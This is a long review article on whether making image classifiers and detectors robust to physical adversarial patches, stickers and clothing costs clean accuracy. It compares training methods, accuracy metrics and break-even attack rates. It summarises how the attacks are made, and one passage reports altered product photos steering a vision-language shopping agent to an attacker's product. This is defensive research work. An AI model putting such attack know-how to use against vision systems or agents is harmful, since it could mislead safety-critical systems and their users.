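# The accuracy–robustness trade-off in physically robust vision models, and whether it can be avoided

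## Physical attacks, clean accuracy and how the cost of robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "stop sign" to a picture. An object detector also draws a box around each thing it finds. An adversarial example is an input designed to make either one err. It can be a photograph of something physically altered, such as a road sign with stickers on it or a person in a patterned sweater. Engineers have several ways to make a model resist such attacks, but the resistant model often gets fewer ordinary pictures right than the model it replaces. This loss is the accuracy–robustness trade-off. Its size depends heavily on the attack, the measure of accuracy and the model used for comparison, and published figures differ in all three.

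### Attacks on real objects

Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames whose colours made a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, laid a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and a classifier's answer changed from banana, with 97% confidence, to toaster, with 99%. Eykholt and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made a road-sign classifier give the attackers' chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

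The toaster sticker is an adversarial patch, a small region whose pixels the attacker can set freely. To make one, the attacker pastes a trial patch into a random training image at a random position, size and angle, measures the probability the network assigns to the target label, and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise it. After many repetitions, the patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. The random variation also helps it work on the street, where, as *AdvScene* (2026) notes, a patch must withstand printing, camera noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and light.

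An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes how attacks progressed from single patches on T-shirts to AdvTexture, a pattern tiled over the whole garment so that it works from every side, and to AdvCaT, which looks like natural camouflage. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks that mostly use patches, stickers and clothing, but it also includes projected light, shadows and acoustic signals.

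Few researchers who work on defences print the attacks they test. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated stickers and glasses on digital images. They therefore called the attacks "physically realizable", meaning that someone could make such changes to a real object without arousing much suspicion. They regard the simulated attacker as somewhat stronger than a real one, who loses some control over the attack when it is printed and photographed.

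### How vulnerable current models are

Measurements from 2026 show that the weakness persists. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using ten ready-made patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022). Each patch fills about 5% of the image. Pintor and colleagues optimized the patches against three networks at once so that they would also work on other networks.

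| Classifier | Patches optimized against it? | Accuracy without patch (%) | Accuracy with patch (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 64.62 | 8.38 | 56.24 |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 66.62 | 10.45 | 56.17 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 76.08 | 29.78 | 46.30 |
| VGG-16 | no | 78.30 | 46.45 | 31.85 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.70 | 60.85 | 21.85 |
| ViT-B/16 | no | 85.10 | 82.68 | 2.42 |
| Swin-Tiny | no | 85.74 | 83.71 | 2.03 |

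ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, which are transformers, a newer family of networks, lost only about 2 points. That may be as much because the attack was poorly suited to transformers as because these networks are robust, since all three target networks belong to the older convolutional family.

Person detectors did worse against patches designed to attack them. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored detectors by average precision (AP), which combines the share of a detector's boxes that are right with the share of objects it finds. On the INRIA pedestrian images, their patches reduced AP to 6.95% for YOLOv9 and 28.40% for the older Faster R-CNN. They treated each detector's own output on unattacked images as the correct answer, which fixes the starting score at 100%, so these figures measure the damage from the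 attack but not ordinary accuracy. For clothing, *AdvTiles* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 86.2% across several person detectors.

Printed attacks on signs still work. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two paper bars covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four undefended networks, each shown the sign from four distances, identified it correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. This is a small sample, but the bars were designed to fool other networks, so the attacker needed no access to the ones tested.

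Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are also vulnerable to altered images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) digitally altered one product photo on each of 60 web-shop pages and asked an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B to choose a product. The agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of the pages. The alterations were visible to a person.

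### Small perturbations and adversarial training

Most of the literature on the trade-off concerns a different attacker, who can change every pixel, but only slightly. In these small-perturbation attacks, no pixel changes by more than a bound ε, typically 4/255 or 8/255 of the full brightness range. This is an ℓ∞ bound, meaning that it limits the largest single change. A patch attacker can't change most of the image but can change one part of it without limit. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* even says that nobody can carry out small-perturbation attacks in the physical world.

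Robustness to small perturbations transfers poorly to patches. Pintor and colleagues found that their patches reduced accuracy about as much in networks trained against small perturbations as in ordinary networks, and Wu and colleagues found that such training gave limited protection against adversarial glasses and stop-sign stickers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the small-perturbation setting is still useful, because it is precise enough for careful work and a model that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. This doesn't show that a model that passes will withstand realistic attacks, so a small-perturbation result, whether an experiment or a proof, needs separate support before anyone applies it to stickers.

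The standard defence has the same form in both settings. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min–max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the network's parameters. The loss L is large when the network's answer is wrong, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of changes δ the attacker may make. In small-perturbation training, S contains changes of at most ε per pixel, while in patch training it contains changes of any strength inside a small region.

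Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the step leaves S, moves back to the nearest permitted change. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked image. An attack becomes less effective as the network changes, so each training step needs a new one.

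The formula allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged, so the loss on a clean image can never exceed the worst-case loss. A network with a worst-case loss near zero would therefore also do well on clean images. In practice, training leaves the worst-case loss far above zero, and the parameters that minimize it may not minimize the ordinary loss, so training for robustness can reduce clean accuracy.

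### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack is a search and can miss harmful changes that exist. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for published ImageNet classifiers trained for robustness. One of them, with a clean accuracy of 69.6%, scored 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, with the same bound ε in both tests.

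The overstatement grows when the attacker ignores the defence. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which JPEG compression of the input cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers optimized their changes through the compression step. Attacks that take the defence into account are called adaptive, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without them to be of very limited use.

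Attack success rates are also hard to compare because papers define them differently. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate as one minus robust accuracy, so any error counts as a success. Pintor and colleagues count only images to which the network gives the attacker's chosen label. By that definition, their patches had almost no success against networks trained for robustness, even though the patches considerably reduced those networks' accuracy.

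Certified accuracy replaces the search with a proof. *MRCert* (2026) gives the usual definition for patches: an image counts if the defended model labels it correctly and a checking procedure confirms that no patch of the permitted kind can change that label. The result is a lower bound. The checks in use are typically sufficient conditions, and an image that fails one may still be safe against every patch. The true figure therefore lies between the two measurements:

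certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Certified accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under an actual attack. For one defended traffic-sign classifier, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 60.0% and an accuracy of 85.7% under an actual digital patch. That patch targeted the undefended model, so the second figure is probably an overestimate of the classifier's robustness. These two figures are not enough to determine how much of the 25.7-point gap comes from a weak attack and how much from a conservative proof.

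### Clean cost and the choice of baseline

Lin and colleagues define clean cost as the undefended model's accuracy on clean inputs minus the defended model's, in percentage points. However, "the undefended model" can refer to several things.

Suppose a network classifies 95% of clean images correctly. Retraining it to resist patch attacks lowers this to 93%, and adding a filter in front of it lowers it to 92%. The loss of clean accuracy is 1 point compared with the retrained network without the filter, 3 points compared with the original network, and 5 points compared with a better off-the-shelf network that reaches 97%, if one is available.

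In published results, too, the measured loss of accuracy depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. Samsinger and colleagues list three defences tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training lowered one network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, a drop of 7.9 points, and a later method lowered another's from 95.6% to 90.0%, a drop of 5.6 points. A randomized defence lowered a third network's from 88% to 80%. This 8-point drop is close to the first, but the third network was less accurate to begin with. Measured against the 95.6% network, the drop is 15.6 points.

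The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. To isolate the effect of a training method, researchers should compare models that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the method. If the defended model was trained on extra images, the undefended one should be too, or the comparison will understate the loss of clean accuracy. A buyer has no reason to care about architecture and should compare the defended model with the best one the budget allows.

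The measured loss also depends on how a defense is run. Lin and colleagues studied a purifier, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, in the hope of removing the attack as well. The noise is random, so each run gives a slightly different image. On questions about text in photographs, the purifier lowered the score by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four runs and by 4.0 points when they took a vote among twenty runs. With 250 questions, the 95% interval around the lower figure ran from 0.5 to 7.6 points, so the true loss could be trivial or serious.

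### The break-even attack rate

A clean cost is worth paying if attacks are common enough. Let q be the share of images that are under attack. The undefended model has clean accuracy a₀ and robust accuracy r₀, and the defended model has a₁ and r₁. If every error does the same harm, the defended model is better overall when

$$(1-q)\,a_1 + q\,r_1 \;>\; (1-q)\,a_0 + q\,r_0$$

Write c = a₀ − a₁ for the clean cost and g = r₁ − r₀ for the gain on attacked images. The condition becomes qg > (1 − q)c, and the two sides are equal at

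$$q = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Samsinger and colleagues derived the same threshold. For the CIFAR-10 network whose clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, they put it at about 17%. If a smaller share of images is attacked, the undefended network classifies more images correctly. If only one image in a thousand is attacked and the defence gains 50 points on those images, it improves overall accuracy only if it lowers clean accuracy by less than about 0.05 points.

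Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reached a similar rule from simpler assumptions in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They assume that every attack on the ordinary network succeeds and that the robust network is as accurate under attack as without it. Then r₀ is zero, g equals a₁, and the threshold reduces to c/a₀. If 1% of inputs are attacks, an ordinary model with 95% accuracy should be replaced only by a robust model with at least 94.05% accuracy. They conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

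That conclusion assumes that an error under attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. If it does k times as much harm, the same derivation gives a threshold of q = c/(c + kg). With k = 10, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops from 17% to about 2%. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars, which suggests a low q for road signs, but a missed stop sign can kill someone.

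Errors in the inputs carry over to the threshold. A weak attack on the defended model inflates r₁ and therefore the gain g, so the break-even rate comes out too low and the defence looks worthwhile at attack rates where it isn't. The value of q also depends on how attackers behave. Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker also weighs costs, and they find that a rational attacker uses every opportunity when attack costs are low. In that case, the relevant value of q is the largest share of images that attackers can reach.

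### Three questions about the trade-off

Arguments about the trade-off often conflate three questions: whether robustness currently reduces clean accuracy, whether the data make that reduction unavoidable, and whether the method makes it unavoidable.

The clean accuracy currently lost to robustness is the difference between a fair baseline's clean accuracy and that of the best defended model. The result holds for the dataset and attack tested, and a better model could later change it.

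The claim that the data make a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable applies to every possible classifier, including those that nobody has built. It means that the attacker can falsify some of the information that helps classify clean images, so no classifier can both use that information and be safe. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) contains the best-known argument that this can happen. Experiments cannot prove the claim, however many models fall short, but a single model with high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy would limit how large the unavoidable trade-off could be for that dataset and attack.

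A drop in clean accuracy that comes from the method depends on particular choices, such as the loss function, the architecture and the size of the training set. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A drop caused by too little capacity should shrink as the network grows, whereas one caused by the data would remain at any network size.

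## Training against adversarial rectangles on traffic signs and faces

Wu and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether patch robustness reduces clean accuracy. Before designing their own method, they checked whether existing training against small perturbations gave enough protection. They then trained a traffic-sign classifier and a face classifier to resist adversarial patches. Clean accuracy fell by several points on signs but hardly changed on faces.

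The face classifier told ten people apart. It started from the weights of VGGFace, a network trained on photographs of 2,622 people, and was trained further on 3,178 photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, with 470 kept for testing. The sign classifier was far smaller, with three convolutional layers and one more layer on top. It learned 16 kinds of American sign from 3,509 pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels. Without a defence, the face classifier got 98.94% of the test photographs right, and the sign classifier got 98.69% of 1,148 validation pictures right. The sticker attack was tested on only 40 stop signs, all of which the undefended network classified correctly without stickers.

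### Small-perturbation training against glasses and stickers

For faces, Wu and colleagues trained networks with bounds of ε = 4/255 and ε = 8/255, using either 7 or 50 PGD steps per training attack. They then added a patch designed to make the network classify the face as one particular person. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy by the share of the photograph the patch covered.

| Training of the face network | No patch | 5% patch | 10% patch | 20% patch |
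|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30 | 80.69 | 41.21 | 9.76 |
| ε = 4/255, 7 steps | 92.28 | 57.05 | 39.15 | 10.52 |
| ε = 4/255, 50 steps | 90.29 | 57.38 | 53.58 | 28.85 |
| ε = 8/255, 7 steps | 66.54 | 27.98 | 23.54 | 18.55 |
| ε = 8/255, 50 steps | 53.68 | 21.80 | 21.15 | 17.79 |

At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy fell by 32.8 points with 7 steps and by 45.6 points with 50. These networks were less accurate than the undefended one under a 5% or 10% patch, and only slightly more accurate under a 20% patch.

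Much of that loss in clean accuracy came from the training procedure. Wu and colleagues also tried curriculum training, which starts with a small ε and raises it in stages. A network trained this way up to ε = 8/255 had 96.84% clean accuracy on the same photographs, a loss of about 2.5 points instead of 33 or more. It still failed to defend against patches, with 44.79% accuracy under the 5% patch.

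Results were similar against adversarial glasses, whose frames covered 6.5% of the image. The best small-perturbation training left accuracy below 40% under strong attacks. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, left accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

The undefended network correctly classified 10 of the 40 stop signs with stickers (25%). The best small-perturbation training, a curriculum up to ε = 16/255, raised this to 17 signs (42.5%) but lowered clean accuracy on the full validation set by 1.7 points.

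Wu and colleagues considered whether the protection was poor because small perturbations are too hard to learn to resist or because they are the wrong attack to train on. Their evidence favours the second explanation. When they attacked the face networks with small perturbations of up to 8/255, the undefended network's accuracy fell to zero, but the network trained by curriculum to the same bound classified 69.36% of the photographs correctly.

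### The rectangular occlusion attack

Glasses and stickers have different shapes, but both cover a limited part of the image with any colours the attacker chooses. Wu and colleagues modelled both as a "rectangular occlusion attack", in which the attacker can place a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pattern.

The most thorough way to compute the attack would be to optimize a pattern at every possible position and keep the most damaging one, but this is too slow to repeat throughout training. They therefore chose the position first and the pattern afterwards. To choose the position, they slid a plain mid-grey rectangle across the image, in steps of 5 pixels on faces and 2 on signs, and picked the position where the network's loss was highest.

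This exhaustive search still runs the network once for every position. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels xᵢ of the original image, which takes only one forward and one backward pass, and gives each possible rectangle R the score

$$s(R) = \sum_{i \in R} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

A high score means small changes to the pixels in that area would strongly affect the loss. The search then tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 highest-scoring positions on a face, or the 10 highest on a sign.

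Once the position is fixed, PGD changes only the pixels inside the rectangle to raise the loss further. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one a real attacker would want.

Adversarial training on these rectangles is called Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). The training rectangles covered about 10% of each face image and about 5% of each sign image.

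Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, object that the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst one for the finished pattern. Searching for a position still works much better than choosing one at random. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, trained networks to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their score was the probability that a network rates a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. With randomly placed training patches, the network scored 0.886 on clean photographs and 0.700 when the attacker could put a small square patch in the best place. With DOA's gradient-guided search over ten candidates, it scored 0.967 and 0.831. The stronger training attack raised both scores, whereas under a simple trade-off the clean score would have fallen.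 They trained no undefended network for comparison, so these figures do not show how much DOA lowers the clean score relative to ordinary training.

### Results on signs and faces

For signs, the table shows clean accuracy on the full validation set and accuracy on the 40 stop signs after a 1,000-step sticker attack.

| Defence of the sign network | Clean accuracy, all signs (%) | Accuracy on attacked stop signs (%) |
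|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69 | 25 |
| Small-perturbation curriculum, ε = 16/255 | 96.95 | 42.5 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22 | 62.5 |
| DOA, gradient search, 10 × 5 pixels, 7 steps | 97.53 | 78 |
| DOA, gradient search, 7 × 7 pixels, 30 steps | 95.82 | 84 |
| DOA, exhaustive search, 7 × 7 pixels, 30 steps | 92.51 | 90.5 |

Across the three DOA rows, each gain in protection comes with some loss in clean accuracy, but other settings don't follow this pattern. Exhaustive search with 20 steps instead of 30 gave 92.74% clean accuracy and 79% on attacked signs. That is about the same protection as the 10 × 5 version, with four or five times the loss in clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues also picked the best settings for their main comparison after seeing such results, so the figures in that comparison are probably somewhat optimistic.

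Forty signs are enough to show that DOA helped, since a rise from 25% to at least 84% is far too large to be chance, but they are too few to rank the versions of DOA. If a network gets 36 of 40 signs right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 77% to 96%, which includes 84%.

All the DOA networks classified every clean stop sign correctly, so their entire loss of clean accuracy came from other signs. A test of clean accuracy on stop signs alone would have shown no trade-off.

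On faces, DOA with a 100 × 50 rectangle and exhaustive search left clean accuracy unchanged at 99.30%. It raised accuracy under a 10% patch from 41.21% to 97.83%, and under a 20% patch from 9.76% to 81.24%. Under a 25% patch, which has two and a half times the area of the training rectangle, accuracy was only 24.19%.

The result showing no loss of clean accuracy was measured on validation photographs. On the 470 test photographs, four versions of DOA had clean accuracies between 97.45% and 98.72%, compared with 98.94% for the undefended network. They made between one and seven more errors than that network, a drop of about 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

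The networks were also robust to shapes not used in training, including eyeglass frames, triangles and a heart that covered 8% of the face. They were not robust to small perturbations, and at ε = 8/255 every DOA face network had zero accuracy.

### The break-even rate for signs

The break-even attack rate is c/(c + g), where c is the accuracy lost on clean images and g is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. Both numbers should come from the same kind of images, so the loss on all signs shouldn't be combined with the gain on stop signs. Wu and colleagues measured both in one test, which put an adversarial patch on validation images of every sign type except the one the patch was designed to imitate.

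With gradient-guided DOA (7 × 7 pixels, 30 steps), clean accuracy on these pictures fell from 98.38% to 94.69%, so c = 3.69 points. Under a patch covering 5% of the image, accuracy rose from 75.87% to 90.68%, so g = 14.81. Under a 10% patch it rose from 58.62% to 88.41%, so g = 29.79. The break-even rates are

$$q_{5\%} = \frac{3.69}{3.69 + 14.81} \approx 20\%, \qquad q_{10\%} = \frac{3.69}{3.69 + 29.79} \approx 11\%$$

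DOA therefore reduces total errors only if at least one sign in five carries the smaller patch, or one in nine carries the larger. Hardly any road has that many attacked signs. If an error under attack does ten times the harm of an ordinary error, the thresholds fall to about 2.4% and 1.2% of signs, which are still high for a public road.

The exhaustive version that did best on attacked stop signs does worse here, with break-even rates of about 32% and 20%. On faces, the best version of DOA had no measured loss of accuracy on clean validation photographs, so by the same formula it gives a net benefit at any attack rate above zero.

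These thresholds depend on how strong the test attack was. The patch had the same pattern for all images and was placed at random positions. An attacker who chose the position for each sign would lower the accuracy of the undefended network further. If DOA remained robust, its gain would then be larger and the threshold lower.

### Why signs lost accuracy and faces did not

Wu and colleagues' experiments differed in several ways, so their results cannot show why the loss of clean accuracy differed between signs and faces. The explanations below are hypotheses.

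One possible explanation is that a rectangle can hide everything that distinguishes one sign from another. Two speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, while a face with one eye covered still has another eye, a nose and a mouth. The share of the image covered can't be the reason, because the rectangles covered twice as much of a face image as of a sign image. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and colleagues measured the effect of hiding different parts of German signs of the same 32 × 32 size. An ordinary network had an error rate of about 3% with a blank square near the border, but between 50% and 59% with a square of the same size over the centre. A network trained on signs with hidden digits has to guess, and it may continue to do so on clean images. This would also fit the perfect score on clean stop signs, which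 can be recognised by their shape.

Pretraining may matter too. The face network started with features learned from a very large collection of faces, whereas the sign network was small and apparently learned only from its 3,509 pictures. Image size may also matter, because a 32 × 32 picture has little detail to lose. The number of classes seems a weaker explanation, since the two tasks had similar numbers, with ten people and 16 signs.

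Li and Ji later used the same signs and 7 × 7 patch size, but trained a second network to produce each patch's pattern and position. Their sign classifier was 98.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 98.7% without a defence, and 94.6% accurate on attacked stop signs. If those figures hold, the small images and hidden digits did not make DOA's loss of 3 to 6 points unavoidable. However, Li and Ji also report 95.8% accuracy under small perturbations of 16/255 for a face network trained against them, while the best comparable network in the original experiment reached about 44% under a 20-step attack. Their small-perturbation attack may have been weak, and the same could be true of their sticker attack.

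Shua, David and Sharif (2024) also tested DOA on seven existing sign designs in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, which is mainly about redesigning signs. They used synthetic pictures and a larger network, ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was 95.81% with DOA and 93.31% with ordinary training. On real photographs of the same kinds of sign, the difference was much larger, at 93.38% against 79.49%. DOA added 100 passes through the training data after an initial 30 of ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

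By contrast, two other results show large drops in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Li and Ji found that it fell from 76.6% to about 62% with both DOA and their own method, even though they started from a pretrained network. However, they used only ten training images per class and did not report results for an undefended network retrained on the same images, so the small training set could account for much of the loss. *AdvFAS* (2023) concerns face anti-spoofing, in which a network decides whether a camera sees a live person or an imitation such as a printed photograph. Adversarial training with patches gave excellent accuracy on attacked images but sharply reduced clean accuracy. Such training can therefore reduce clean accuracy on faces too, and the loss probably depends as much on the task as on the object.

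### Stronger attacks and real photographs

DOA's protection looks weaker in later tests. Shua and colleagues attacked their signs with four stickers that together covered about 5% of the image, each placed to do the most damage. Accuracy with DOA was 67.53%, well below the 84% to 90.5% in the original stop-sign test, although the data and network also differed. They also found that robust accuracy varied widely between training runs, and that DOA failed altogether on a third type of network, VGG.

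*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the original work, retrained five face-recognition networks with DOA on 100 people instead of ten. It tested them against adversarial glasses, stickers and a new attack, a grid of colours on a face mask. The mask fooled four of the five networks more than 70% of the time. The VGGFace version, which is closest to the original experiment, was right more than 70% of the time against glasses and stickers but did badly against masks. This may be because a mask covers much more of the face than the training rectangle did. Area can't be the whole explanation, though, because on another network, FaceNet, DOA cut the mask's success rate from 100% to 24% but was much less effective against glasses and stickers.

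All of these attacks were simulated digitally. Wu and colleagues expect DOA to do at least as well against printed attacks, but Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, give a reason to doubt this. Lighting, curved surfaces and blur change how a sticker looks to the camera, so a defence tuned to clean digital stickers may do worse on photographs of real ones. Zhao and Stamm tested their own defences on photographs of 90 signs with real stickers, but Wu and colleagues did not test DOA this way.

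## Patch training that left clean accuracy intact

Training against adversarial rectangles lowered the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' sign classifier by about 1 to 6 points. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained networks against a similar attack and found no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 or on a subset of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with 43 kinds of sign. Both datasets had 32 × 32 images. The networks resisted patches far better than ordinarily trained networks did, but the researchers allowed no patch in the middle of the image, where the object usually is.

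### An attack that moves the patch

The patch is a square of 8 × 8 pixels and covers 6.25% of the image. Wu and colleagues had fixed a rectangle's position before working on its pattern, whereas Rao and colleagues adjust both together. Let x be the image, let δ hold the patch's colours, and let the mask m be 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is then

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

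where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attack starts with random colours at a random permitted position. At each step it adjusts the patch's colours to raise the loss, as in PGD. It then tries the patch 2 pixels further up, down, left and right, and moves it to the position with the highest loss. If no move raises the loss, the patch stays where it is. Each image gets its own patch, and any wrong label counts as a success.

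Trying four directions takes four extra runs of the network per step, so a faster version tries one direction chosen at random. Both versions check only neighbouring positions and can get stuck at one that is bad for the network but not the worst. Trying every position takes much more computation on large images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) uses a grid of 12,544 positions per image for *ImageNet-Patch*'s ready-made patches.

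During training, half of each batch consists of clean images and half of attacked ones. The network's parameters θ therefore minimize the sum of two average losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta} L(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta,\,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x,\,y)\big]\Big\}$$

The training attack takes 25 steps from a single starting point. Rao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from scratch for each version of the attack. They also trained an ordinary network and one on images with patches of random colours at random positions.

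### Clean and robust error

The main test attacked each image from 33 random starts, 30 with 100 steps and three with 1,000. An image counted as an error if any attempt succeeded. The table gives error rates in percent under the four-direction search attack.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 |
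| Random colours, random position | 9.1 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 10.1 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial, random position | 9.1 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial, one-direction search | 8.7 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial, four-direction search | 8.8 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, the four-direction version raises clean accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and leaves it unchanged on GTSRB. Taken at face value, these results mean it is worth using at any attack rate above zero.

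The differences in clean accuracy are small, however. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 0.9 points is 90 images, and because each row reports only one trained network, some of that difference could be due to chance in training. The GTSRB subset has only 1,273 test images, so an error rate of 2.7% is about 34 images, and the full range of clean error rates, from 2.0% to 2.7%, is a difference of about nine. If the two networks' errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval around the observed difference of zero extends about 1.25 points either way, so a real loss of one point is possible.

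The choice of baseline matters here too. Adding patches of random colours to ordinary training takes little extra compute and accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 points gained on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, it reduced clean error to 2.0%. Compared with that baseline, four-direction training loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy and gains 69.3 points under attack, so the break-even attack rate is about 1%.

Robustness on CIFAR-10 also remains poor. The best network in the table fails on 45.1% of attacked images, even though the patch never touches the centre of the image.

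### More steps, more errors

The same CIFAR-10 network had a much lower error, 24.4%, under a weaker attack with 50 steps and three starts. Rao and colleagues examined the effect of attack strength in more detail on the network trained with randomly placed adversarial patches. They attacked it with patches that also stayed at random positions.

| Steps per start | Starts | Error under attack (%) |
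|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 3 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 30 | 33.0 |
| 500 | 3 | 37.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 57.2 |

The error hardly changes between 10 and 100 attack steps, then triples between 100 and 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 could easily conclude that the attack had converged. The error was still rising at 1,000 steps, so the true robust error is probably higher than the reported one.

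Attack strength during training also matters. Rao and colleagues compared training methods that each ran the network 50 times to build a patch. On CIFAR-10, training with 50 gradient steps at a random position produced a network with 35.7% error under the four-direction attack, while ten steps with a four-direction search produced one with 56.5%. The 35.7% is also lower than the 45.1% in the main table, which took 125 runs per patch, so optimizing the pattern well seems to have mattered more than choosing the position well. Their table of clean errors does not include the network with 35.7% error.

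Patch position mattered more on signs. A patch fixed near the top left corner fooled the ordinary sign network on only 12.5% of images, while randomly placed patches fooled it on 95.4%. With 50 runs per patch, the one-direction search produced the most robust sign network, which had 10.4% error.

### The protected centre

Rao and colleagues did not let patches overlap the central 10 × 10 pixels, so that they wouldn't hide the features that determine the correct label. They report that accuracy dropped significantly without this rule, for example in the network trained on patches of random colours, but they give no figure. Those patches are not attacks, so the drop must have come from covering the object.

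The rule excludes 289 of the 625 possible positions for an 8 × 8 patch, or 46%, even though the protected centre makes up less than 10% of the image. The remaining 336 positions all lie in a frame 11 pixels wide, and are few enough that a final test could try every one instead of relying on the greedy search.

For traffic signs, the excluded positions are probably the most harmful ones, because a patch there can hide the symbol or digits. An attacker has no reason to avoid these positions, and no training can recover a symbol or digits that the patch hides, which is the basic idea behind proofs that robustness can reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues allowed rectangles in any position, which may be why their sign classifier lost accuracy and this one did not, although the signs, the networks and the mix of clean and attacked images also differed.

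### Regularization and other explanations

Rao and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy stayed intact because patched images, unlike slightly perturbed ones, lie far from clean images, so what the network learns about patched images would have little effect on how it treats clean ones. Training on patched images might even act as regularization, discouraging the network from memorizing its training images. They expected this but did not test it.

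The distance between the patched and clean distributions is a weak argument on its own, because it can support the opposite conclusion. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) also assumes that patched images follow a different distribution from clean ones, but it predicts that training on them will shift the network's decision boundary and reduce clean accuracy.

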